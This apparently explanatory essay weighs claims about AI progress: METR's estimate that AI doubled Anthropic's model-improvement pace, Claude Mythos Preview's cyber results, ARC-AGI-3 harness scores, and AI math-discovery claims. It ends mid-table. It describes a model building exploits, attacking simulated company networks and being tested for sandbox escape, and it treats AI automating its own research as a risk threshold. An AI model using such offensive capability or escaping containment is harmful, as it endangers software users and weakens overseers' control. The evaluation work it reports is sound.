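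The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of February to June 2025, used by experts on code they knew well. Becker and colleagues said at the time that better systems might soon speed up the same developers. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities that have since grown fast and become harder to measure. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help in October 2026, up from 23% in March. Their success rate ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. None of this shows how much faster an experienced developer now works on a mature project, and METR's attempt to repeat its measurement broke down. But a sceptic who cites the 19% as a fact about present tools is claiming more than the evidence shows,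 as is an enthusiast who treats a feeling of speed as a measurement.

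## Anthropic staff who reported a twelvefold gain

In October 2026, staff at Anthropic estimated that they were about 12 times as productive with its best internal model as they would be without AI. METR, which was examining the company's records at the time, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Both estimates could be correct despite the sixfold difference, because one is of staff productivity and the other is of how fast the models improve.

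### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, and Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time people. According to METR's summary, reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures for training compute (the computing power used to train a model), headcount, estimates of algorithmic progress, records of code output and internal surveys. They also interviewed key staff about 15 times. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, as Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out, so they worked from Anthropic's scores.

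Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but it called this estimate very uncertain and thought other causes had mattered a good deal in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers did not agree on a figure, and one told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

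The 80% means that AI doesn't get credit for the whole doubling. If progress rose from 1 unit a year to 2 and AI caused 80% of the increase, the pace without the additional help from AI would have been 1.2 units a year. AI would therefore have multiplied the pace by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.7.

### The emoji vote

The twelvefold figure is the average from informal Slack polls in which staff voted with emoji. METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. According to Infobae, this was because staff put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person is not the same as a gain for the whole company.

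METR had earlier discounted an Anthropic staff survey that the company was using to support a reassuring conclusion, so its doubts about the Slack polls are not a sign that it distrusts self-reports only when they are high. In May, METR (2026) reviewed a report in which Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research was very low. METR agreed, based on other evidence, but found that the survey did little to support the conclusion. The sample was small, the framing and choice of answers were poor, and people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one.

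"Twelve times as productive" is also vague. When a figure of four times circulated in April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposed a precise meaning for it: Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if its technical employees could instead do four hours of work in every hour, including meetings, thinking and writing. Redwood, an AI safety research organisation, thought a fourfold gain in this sense very unlikely, and a twelvefold gain would be far less likely. But an employee who votes for 12 may be thinking only of the tasks she hands to the model, including some she would never have done by hand.

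### How the index measures progress

METR's measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A plain average would be misleading, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. Epoch AI's method resembles the one examiners use to compare pupils who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a steepness a, and looks for the values that best fit all the known scores through the formula

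expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))).

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. Once every model has a value for capability (C), researchers can plot these values against time to measure how fast they rise. METR estimates that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

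Including the unreleased models on the chart affects this result by making a lasting change of pace look more plausible. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October. thezvi accepts that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace.

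As Brinsa explains, the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the uncertainty from the choice of models. It also depends on an assumed spread of easy and hard tasks within each benchmark. When METR varied that assumption, its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

In an invented example, four successive models score 50%, 73%, 88% and 95% on one benchmark. With *a* set to 1, the formula above gives nearly equal capability gains of 1.0, 1.0 and 0.95. If task difficulties instead follow a normal distribution, which has fewer extremely hard tasks, the gains are 0.61, 0.56 and 0.47, so the last is almost a quarter smaller than the first. The same scores can therefore show steady progress or a slowdown, depending on the assumed distribution. The choice matters most near the top of a benchmark, where Anthropic's models increasingly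 score.

The 1.9 figure may be too high for other reasons. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caution that the acceleration may be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, so messier work may not have sped up as much. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow, or its early scores may have understated its models' abilities, and either would inflate the ratio. When METR fitted the trend to models from all developers, it found an acceleration of only 1.4. According to Bot Mutiny, METR says the difference may be because the early Anthropic figures were too low or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

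In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that benchmark designers favour tasks with a clear right answer over messy work, and that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research than the benchmark trends imply. He uses little Anthropic data because the company hasn't released any that is as detailed. His evidence is therefore a reason to doubt that the doubling extends to all research, but it doesn't show that Anthropic's benchmark progress failed to double.

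The index can also understate progress. METR found signs that it has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the world, and that some growth rates had risen again recently. A single trend line fitted to the whole year would miss part of a rise late in the year.

### From individual gains to company gains

The twelvefold and twofold figures have different baselines. Staff compared their work with AI to the same work without it, whereas METR compared Anthropic's present pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025, when staff already had AI tools. If those tools had, hypothetically, tripled an employee's productivity by the end of that period, a twelvefold gain today would make her only four times as productive as she was then.

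The larger difference is between a person and a company. Suppose a research project has stages that must follow one another, and AI speeds up only some of them. If a share p of the original time runs s times faster and the rest is unchanged, the whole project runs faster by

speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s).

Suppose staff on a 100-day project spend 55 days writing code, preparing experiments and analysing results, and 45 days waiting for training runs and other people's decisions. If AI makes the first part 12 times faster, it takes about 4.6 days, but the waiting still takes 45. The whole project then takes 49.6 days, about twice as fast as before, although the staff can truthfully report a twelvefold gain on the work they did.

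| Share of the process that runs 12 times faster | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|
| 25% | 1.3 |
| 55% | 2.0 |
| 73% | 3.0 |
| 90% | 5.7 |
| 100% | 12 |

The 55% is illustrative, and nobody outside Anthropic knows the true share. With a twelvefold personal gain, shares from 25% to 73% would produce METR's whole range of 1.3 to 3. But the calculation doesn't confirm the staff's figure, because a fourfold gain on two-thirds of the work would also double the overall speed.

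Personal gains can grow quickly with little effect on the company, because AI speeds up only part of the work. The Indian Express notes that staff had reported about half as large a gain a few months before, with an earlier model, Mythos 5. If AI speeds up 55% of a project's work, a rise in the gain on that part from 6 times to 12 times takes the whole project from 1.85 times its old speed to 2.02. Even if AI did that part instantly, the project could run only about 2.2 times as fast.

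*Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) describes what might make up the unchanged part. A team can write and debug an experiment in hours instead of days, but testing the idea still takes electricity, clean data and time on a computing cluster. Faster staff also queue for the same machines. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more of them. If they used to skip the least promising ideas, they will learn less on average from the additional experiments than they did from the old ones.

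The formula is too simple in at least one way that would make it underestimate the gain. People keep working while a training run finishes, and AI may help them get more from each run by catching mistakes before it starts. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thinks the doubling already rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute would stop faster researchers from speeding up progress, but he still finds it plausible that compute will become a bottleneck later. METR saw no evidence of a major obstacle in the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding, and its view of the obstacles changed several times as it learned more.

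These positions lead to different predictions. If the true share were 55% and stayed there, the company could never exceed 2.2 times its old speed, so a later measurement of 3 times the old speed would show that AI had taken over more of the process.

### Low estimates from the company and from outsiders

Doubt about the staff's estimates began well before the twelvefold figure. An earlier Anthropic system card (the document a company publishes about a model's abilities and risks) reported that heavy users estimated their own gain at a median of twofold and a mean of more than threefold. The forum user wunan replied, "I basically just don't believe it", and cited METR's 2025 trial. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also urged caution about the company's own numbers, reporting that engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code a day but that this was almost certainly more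 than the true gain in productivity.

The company's estimates of its overall speedup were much lower. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that AI made its research significantly faster but did not yet double its speed (Benzinga, 2026). It also said it had become less confident of this because its most concrete tests no longer registered further improvement.

METR also read a private version of the report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2, according to Brinsa. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied 1.97. It was therefore defensible to describe the central estimate as "less than 2", but a reader of the public version could not tell whether that meant 1.97 or 1.3. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating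 AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

Anthropic's later figures were also lower than METR's. thezvi recalls estimates of at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September, and about 1.7 in the card for Haiku 5.5. METR got 1.9 instead of 1.7 because it added newer unreleased models. METR's figure shares a method and most of its data with the 1.7 estimate, so it is an update of that estimate and not an independent confirmation.

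Some outsiders had expected even less. The same newsletter reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 this year, and that METR's own team had not expected a substantial one. They had serious reasons, since research tends to get harder as the easy discoveries run out, and past progress had depended heavily on more compute. Doubling the pace of progress without faster growth in compute would therefore need a very large increase in something else. METR's estimate is evidence against the low forecasts but does not quite refute them, because the top of Greenblatt's range meets the bottom of METR's.

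So if METR is roughly right, the staff's personal estimates were far too high when taken as estimates of company speed, and the official and outside estimates were somewhat too low. The staff were right that something large was happening, though a personal multiple is a poor guide to its size, as the sceptics said. Some sceptics went on to assume that the effect on the company must be small.

A twofold speedup also matters under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how the company will handle risks as its models improve. As Cotra (2026) summarises it in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic meets the relevant threshold when overall progress runs, or the company expects it to run, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI automation is a plausible cause. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic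 said that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version, thinks the company has already crossed it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the mid-July models had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, but agrees that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

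A small change in the baseline could decide the question either way. The policy uses the fastest sustained rate from before AI mattered much, while METR used the average rate over 19 months. If the fastest earlier rate was 10% higher than METR's average, METR's ratio of 2 becomes about 1.8 under the policy. If AI was already helping noticeably during those 19 months, the right baseline may be lower and the ratio higher.

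### Evidence that only METR has seen

Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR kept control of its conclusions and could say when they depended on redacted evidence, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal. Researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to fit the redacted evidence together, so another team might have interpreted it differently.

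Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints in full. He accepts that they make METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. This is a reasonable argument for redacting methods that competitors could copy, but a weaker one for redacting evidence that would reveal only how fast Anthropic is moving, and outsiders can't tell how much of the hidden material is of each kind. Zvi Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which might let legislators examine the evidence without handing it to competitors.

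Anthropic has conflicting interests in how fast its progress appears. It planned to sell shares to the public later in November, in what KSL says could be the largest such sale ever, and rapid progress may attract investors. But an official finding that AI had doubled the company's pace would meet one of the conditions of its own threshold, and would be awkward given chief executive Dario Amodei's call in September for the industry to slow down. A reader therefore can't simply discount Anthropic's figures on the assumption that it wants them to be high.

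METR has interests as well. It takes no payment from the companies it assesses, but it accepts free use of their models and depends on them for access. Bot Mutiny reports that one team member had discussed a job at Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without this conflict reviewed the person's work. METR disclosed this itself, along with the risk of losing future access if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that Anthropic had cancelled a planned check of how the company divides its compute between capabilities and safety.

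Anthropic chose which evidence the public could see, but METR saw the rest and published its overall judgement. The redactions are therefore less damaging than if a seller ran ten tests and reported only the one it passed. The likelihood ratio then depends mainly on how often METR would report a doubling when none had happened. Suppose a reader puts this at 0.2, and the chance of such a report after a real doubling at 0.8. The ratio is 4, which raises an initial credence of 30% to 63%. METR's earlier scepticism is a reason to put the chance of a mistaken report fairly low. McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own, but this adds little, since he saw the same data and has a stake in how the public sees them.

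Some of the conclusions also depend more on the redacted material than others. Outsiders can partly check the growth in benchmark scores, because Epoch AI publishes its method and many of the models are public. They have much less evidence for checking the 80% share due to AI and the absence of bottlenecks, because Anthropic withheld estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. The first conclusion therefore deserves more confidence than the other two. Forecasts that rest on all three deserve even less, including Cotra's calculation that compounding acceleration would naively lead to superintelligence within a year.

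McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis within weeks, including where the company stands relative to its scaling policy. It would be most useful if it gave the date and index score of each unreleased model, so that others could refit the trend with different assumptions about task difficulty. Listing how long each stage of model development took in 2025 and in 2026 would also let them replace the invented 55% with a measured share.

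## The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders can't see most of the records behind Anthropic's claims about its own pace. They had a better chance of checking its 7 April 2026 claims about a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, because a government institute and dozens of companies could soon try the model.

### What Anthropic claimed

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) said that Mythos had found "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" (software flaws that an attacker could use), including some in every major operating system and browser. Many were zero-days, meaning flaws that the software's developers didn't know about. Anthropic added that, without human guidance, the model had found nearly all of the flaws the company described in detail and had developed many exploits (working methods of attack). The company said AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans"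 at finding and exploiting flaws.

Anthropic's examples included a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times. For many flaws that developers had not yet fixed, Anthropic published only a cryptographic hash, a short string computed from a document. Once the company releases the document, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the text hasn't changed. This keeps Anthropic from swapping in a better finding later, but it doesn't show that the original finding is real.

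Anthropic did not release the model to the public, on the grounds that attackers could use it too. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations, with up to $100 million in usage credits.

People can check some of these claims by counting the flaws and looking up which products they affect. But the announcement didn't give the size of the "leap" in skill it claimed, or describe any contest in which Mythos had beaten all but the most skilled humans.

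### The browser test

The best-known number from the launch comes from a test on the Firefox browser in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found 50 categories of crash in Firefox 147. In each trial, Anthropic gave the model the whole collection, told it which category to start from, and asked it to turn a flaw into an attack that could run code of its choice. Anthropic ran five trials per category, 250 in all. The card presents the results as charts. According to *Section 3*, a third-party summary, Mythos gained full control in 72.4% of trials, or 181. For Opus 4.6 the figure was 0.8%, or 2 trials, according to the companion page *Firefox 147*.

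Anthropic found that almost every success relied on the same two flaws. When it repeated the test without them, the rate of full control fell to 4.4% (11 of 250 trials).

The 72% shows that Mythos could reliably pick the two most exploitable flaws out of a large collection and complete an attack with them, which Opus 4.6 almost never managed. It is not the share of Firefox flaws that Mythos can exploit, since the model gained full control through only four distinct flaws. It also doesn't show that Mythos could take over a Firefox user's computer, because Anthropic had left out the process sandbox, which confines a web page's code, and other layers of defence. The test didn't measure how well Mythos finds flaws, because Opus 4.6 had already found the crashes.

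People can easily leave out these conditions when they repeat the results. In 80,000 Hours' *How scary is Claude Mythos?* (2026), Rob Wiblin said that Opus 4.6 could turn a Firefox bug it had identified into "something really bad" 1% of the time, and that Mythos could do it 72% of the time. A listener would probably assume that the test used the ordinary browser and that the model had found the bugs itself.

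Sceptics can misread the 4.4% as well. Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, had fixed all the flaws in the test in Firefox 148, so the figure doesn't show that Mythos succeeded only because two of them were already fixed. Those two stood out because they were easy to exploit. The 4.4% does reveal a weakness, because Mythos sometimes succeeded with other flaws, and a perfect attacker could have chosen one of those every time and scored 100%. But an attacker needs only one success, and if attempts were independent, a 4.4% chance per attempt would give about an even chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. Mythos also made some progress about as often without the two flaws, scoring 84.0% with them and 85.2% without them when partial control is counted.

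### The dispute over credulity

Wiblin's account is the main example of uncritical coverage in *Against Credulous AI Hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many members worry about advanced AI. The post argues that commentators treat advertising as fact, rely on benchmarks that nobody has validated, and ignore negative results.

The author regards a launch document as advertising to customers and investors, because a new model costs billions of dollars and may attract billions more. The author concludes that such documents deserve much more scepticism, not that they are false. The author also raises the possibility that Mythos was not ready for release and that Anthropic announced it to build excitement before selling shares.

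One commenter replied that a false claim would soon be exposed. This is a good reason to believe the claims that other people can check. If Anthropic had made up flaws in every major operating system, Apple and Microsoft would have asked to see the ones in their own products. But the argument gives little support to the claim of "a leap", which is too vague to disprove.

Another commenter found it odd marketing to call a product extremely dangerous and to publish long documents about its faults. The two are separate, and a warning about danger also implies to buyers that the product is powerful. A further commenter recalled that OpenAI had once called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. A company might therefore give such a warning whether or not it was true, which keeps the likelihood ratio close to 1.

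Admitting failures does much less to sell a model. Anthropic's system card reports that Mythos found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox, and that it failed a simulated attack on operational technology, the systems that run physical equipment. It also reports that staff made several early claims that Mythos had independently delivered a major research contribution. When Anthropic followed these up, each contribution was real but smaller than staff had first thought, or different.

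The post's author had also cited an "independent analysis" in which much smaller open models found many of the same flaws. The analysis came from AISLE, a company that sells an AI system for finding vulnerabilities. A commenter pointed out that AISLE gains if people believe the harness matters more than the model. The commenter also objected that AISLE had shown the models the relevant code, so they did not have to search for the flaws, and that it had not reported how often they raised false alarms.

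AISLE's founder later joined the discussion and disclosed his role. He said a Berkeley study ranks AISLE above Anthropic in four of eight categories, and named those four. He didn't name the other four or say who leads in them.

If a commercial interest justifies discounting Anthropic's claims, it justifies discounting AISLE's too. Either company could call its own system the best at little risk, even if it wasn't. But a vulnerability that the software's maintainer has confirmed deserves the same weight whichever company found it, because the maintainer has no stake in either company's sales.

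The post argues that few developers have shown that their benchmarks measure the ability they name, and that models may have seen the answers, or very similar questions, in training. One commenter doubted that this mattered much, because few people on the forum were changing their views because of raw scores. Anthropic had partly conceded the point about cyber tests. Mythos and Opus 4.6 both scored 100% on the hacking benchmark Cybench, which made it useless for comparing them, so the company turned to real software. That largely removes the problem of memorised answers, because a model can't have memorised a flaw that nobody had reported. The Firefox test doesn't have this advantage, and the post reasonably questions whether Mythos had seen the two patched bugs in training.

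The negative results the author has in mind are mostly general, such as studies in which language models learn superficial patterns that fail when the task changes slightly. A commenter answered that people have argued confidently for fundamental limits since the first language models, without much success, and asked what evidence would persuade the author. General limits are also little help in judging whether this model finds flaws in this software. The failures in Anthropic's own system card are more relevant, though one of them soon went out of date.

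### What outsiders found

The most informative early test came from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which depends on companies for access to their models but has no product to sell. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to capture, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos did not complete a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", which represents operational technology.

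In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos had finished the company network in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 on the company network is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least this large would arise about 37% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). The Cooling Tower result is better evidence, since no model had completed it before.

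AISI's networks had no active defenders, and triggering alarms carried no penalty for the model. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access to them. AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, argued that Mythos was close to the existing trend. Whether he is right depends on which trend he means, but METR's data on software tasks support him. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that the model completes at a given success rate, such as 50% or 80%. AISI calculated from METR's data that the 80% horizon had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, and that including Mythos shortens the doubling time only to 4 months. But doubling every 4.2 months means growing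 about sevenfold in a year, so a model can be on trend and still be far better than its predecessors.

METR estimated a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Mythos, with a wide margin of error. It warned that its tasks can't reliably measure longer horizons. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, researchers need tasks that it fails about as often as it completes, and METR had too few tasks that hard. Two outsiders had made estimates from the launch data. Donahue's *How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (2026) estimated 16 hours, and Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* estimated 87. Both estimates are compatible with METR's lower bound.

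METR (2026) had cautioned in January that time horizons vary greatly between kinds of work, and were 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software. A result near the software trend therefore doesn't show how far Mythos had advanced in hacking.

Marcus's argument is weaker for cyber tasks alone. AISI found that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both substantially exceeded its earlier trend, though it couldn't tell whether a faster trend had begun. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which test exploit development. It placed Mythos about 7 months ahead of trend, with a 90% interval from 3 to 13 months, and GPT-5.5 about 3 months ahead. According to Epoch, some people saw no difference between the two models because they had used results from an early version of Mythos, which was weaker than the one partners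 received in April.

The claim that the model was much better at exploiting flaws has therefore held up well, and Anthropic's researchers have since emphasized it more. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write that they were most concerned by the model's ability to turn flaws into complete attacks.

The evidence for a leap in *finding* flaws is weaker, because the partners changed their effort and their model at the same time. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while it tested Mythos, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) also credits "other AI models". Epoch found that serious published vulnerabilities across 21 organisations exceeded their 2025 level by 142% in April and 262% in May. But the $100 million in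 credits paid for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget.

The curl project, which maintains a widely used data transfer tool, allows a rough comparison between AISLE and Mythos. According to commenters on the forum post, AISLE scanned the code first and found five vulnerabilities that received entries in the public catalogue. Mythos then found one. The order favoured AISLE, because a later scanner has fewer flaws left to find, but AISLE's founder reports that it scanned the code again after Mythos and found six more. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that Mythos found more advanced kinds of flaws than earlier tools had. The internet company Cloudflare ran other models through the same harness as Mythos, and they found a fair number of the same bugs but couldn't combine them into a working attack.

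The security expert Bruce Schneier says in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security) that it is "just not true" that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models. Curl's experience supports his claim, but one heavily checked project can't establish it for all software. Epoch is more cautious and considers the gain in finding flaws unclear. It thinks Mythos probably helps most by raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws matter. A fair test would give several models the same code, harness and budget.

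The claim of "thousands of high-severity vulnerabilities" depends on who rates the severity. WaveSpeedAI, a vendor's blog, relays Anthropic's launch figure that expert reviewers agreed exactly with the model's severity rating in 89% of 198 reports. Anthropic's progress report of 22 May, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), describes a much larger check. Mythos had rated 6,202 flaws in open-source software as high or critical. Reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, examined 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the high or critical rating.

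Maintainers have been stricter about severity. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's public ledger about five months after the launch. Among findings that both the model and the maintainers had rated, the model rated 91.5% as high or critical and the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but readers can check his figures against the ledger.

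The claim of "thousands" of serious flaws is probably correct even by the maintainers' ratings, though the model's own severity ratings are too high. If 90.6% of the 6,202 flaws are real, and maintainers would confirm the rating for 56% of those (51.3 ÷ 91.5), about 3,100 are serious, not counting any in the partners' own products. This estimate assumes that the flaws people have examined are typical of the rest, which they may not be.

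Garrity also found only 202 fixes in the ledger, 0.8% of the 26,153 findings that Anthropic claimed. About 90% of the findings had not yet reached the ledger, so the low share doesn't mean that the rest were false. The 245 findings that Anthropic had withdrawn are more troubling because they outnumber the fixes, although withdrawing a report usually takes less time than repairing software. Anthropic's dashboard lists 421 fixes rather than 202. Schneier objects that the company withholds the details needed to make sense of its data. Anthropic says that attackers could use unfixed flaws, which is a good reason to hide those flaws but doesn't explain why its published totals disagree.

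Other claims remain largely untested. Nobody has published a contest between Mythos and security researchers of varying skill, so the "all but the most skilled humans" claim rests on judgements such as Mozilla's, which, in Epoch's summary, rated Mythos equal to elite researchers. Outsiders can't yet fully confirm the claim that Mythos found flaws in every major operating system and browser, because Anthropic has disclosed only some of the flaws. The danger of a general release is even harder to test, because Anthropic held the model back. Sceptics note that GPT-5.5 launched without a catastrophe, but by Epoch's measure it was weaker than the version of Mythos that partners received.

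### Two scores on one day

On 3 September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its benchmark ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness that the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% with a harness that included features OpenAI designed to manage what the model keeps in view during a long task. OpenAI says that Astra "saturates" the benchmark, which fits only the higher score.

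How much weight a launch claim like this deserves depends partly on who ran the test. Here the foundation produced both numbers, so the gap can't come from a company evaluating its own work. With Mythos, Anthropic ran the Firefox test and AISI ran the network simulations, which is a reason to give AISI's results more weight.

The reader should also ask about the conditions, including the harness, the budget, the defences and the exact version of each model. The 62.7% better indicates how Astra compares with rival models, while the 99.9% better indicates what it can do with software built to suit it. Companies sometimes mix such conditions within one comparison. Lawrence Chan's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024) describes how OpenAI reported 88.7% for GPT-4o on a test of academic knowledge, using a prompt that made the model reason step by step, beside scores that rival models had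 achieved without that help. Under the rivals' conditions, GPT-4o scored 87.2%.

The tasks behind a score also matter. Both of Astra's scores are for puzzles, so even 99.9% doesn't show that the model can do a job. In the Firefox test, nearly all the successes in 250 trials came from two flaws, so the sample was narrower than the number of trials suggested.

Readers will find it hardest to see what the company left out, though earlier announcements can help. Chan noticed that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-4o included only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3 Opus, and wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse on the other four. He also found that Anthropic had compared Claude 3 Opus with year-old scores for GPT-4, when OpenAI already offered a newer version that beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks used to test both. In Chan's experience, specific statements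 about scores in launch posts are almost always correct, but the headlines often mislead.

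## Claims that an AI made a discovery

Sometimes the specific statement is wrong as well as the headline. Around the weekend of 18 October 2025, Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's vice president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and made progress on 11 others. GPT-5 had actually found existing papers that solved the problems. Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems* (2025) quotes Thomas Bloom, a mathematician whose website catalogues the many hundreds of problems Paul Erdős posed, calling the post "a dramatic misrepresentation".

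The claim changed as people repeated it. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI, wrote that the ten problems were "listed as open". Weil changed this to "previously unsolved", and later deleted his post. Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) reports that "open" on Bloom's website means only that "I personally am unaware of a paper which solves it". For a famous conjecture, that is nearly the same as "unsolved", because Bloom would hear of a proof, but many of the more than 1,200 problems on his site are obscure enough that he could miss a published solution.

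### Correctness, novelty and autonomy

Weil's post conflated three questions: whether the solutions were correct, whether they were new, and how much the AI had done by itself. The solutions may all have been correct, but they weren't new. GPT-5's contribution was to find them in papers that Bloom had missed. That is useful, but it takes a different ability from proving theorems.

Specialists can check a proof by reading it, but this may take months or years for a major result. Adamczewski and Bloom report in *FrontierMath Erdős* that even for the ten shorter problems of a recent challenge called First Proof, the organisers used thirty referees to review 39 attempts. Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, removes much of this labour, but translating a proof into Lean can be a large project. One OpenAI proof took 18 pages of ordinary mathematics and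 1.2 million lines of Lean. Someone must also confirm that the Lean version states the original problem, because the software will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem.

Novelty is easier to refute than to confirm, because one earlier paper is enough to refute it and nobody can search everything that mathematicians have written. People argue longer about results that are only partly new. In August 2026, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and said that the problems had "seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Scientific American reports that specialists who spent days on the nearly 250-page paper thought two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. The results may still be new, since mathematicians often make progress by combining known ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom add that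 a small change to a known method may solve a famous problem, and that experts need time to tell a new idea from a repackaged one.

To judge how much of a discovery an AI made on its own, people need the prompts, the discarded attempts and any hints from staff. Usually only the company has these. Once the company releases the model, outsiders can also give it the same problem.

### Sixty-eight problems and a fixed budget

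Epoch AI designed a test in 2026 whose rules settle in advance many of the questions raised by a claim that an AI made a discovery. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open on his website, picking difficult ones whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a computing budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It could use an offline library of 476,000 papers but had no internet access or human help. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean.

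Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Epoch then made further attempts with Astra, using larger budgets and different agent setups. Astra solved five problems across all attempts.

| Problem | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
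|---|---|---|---|
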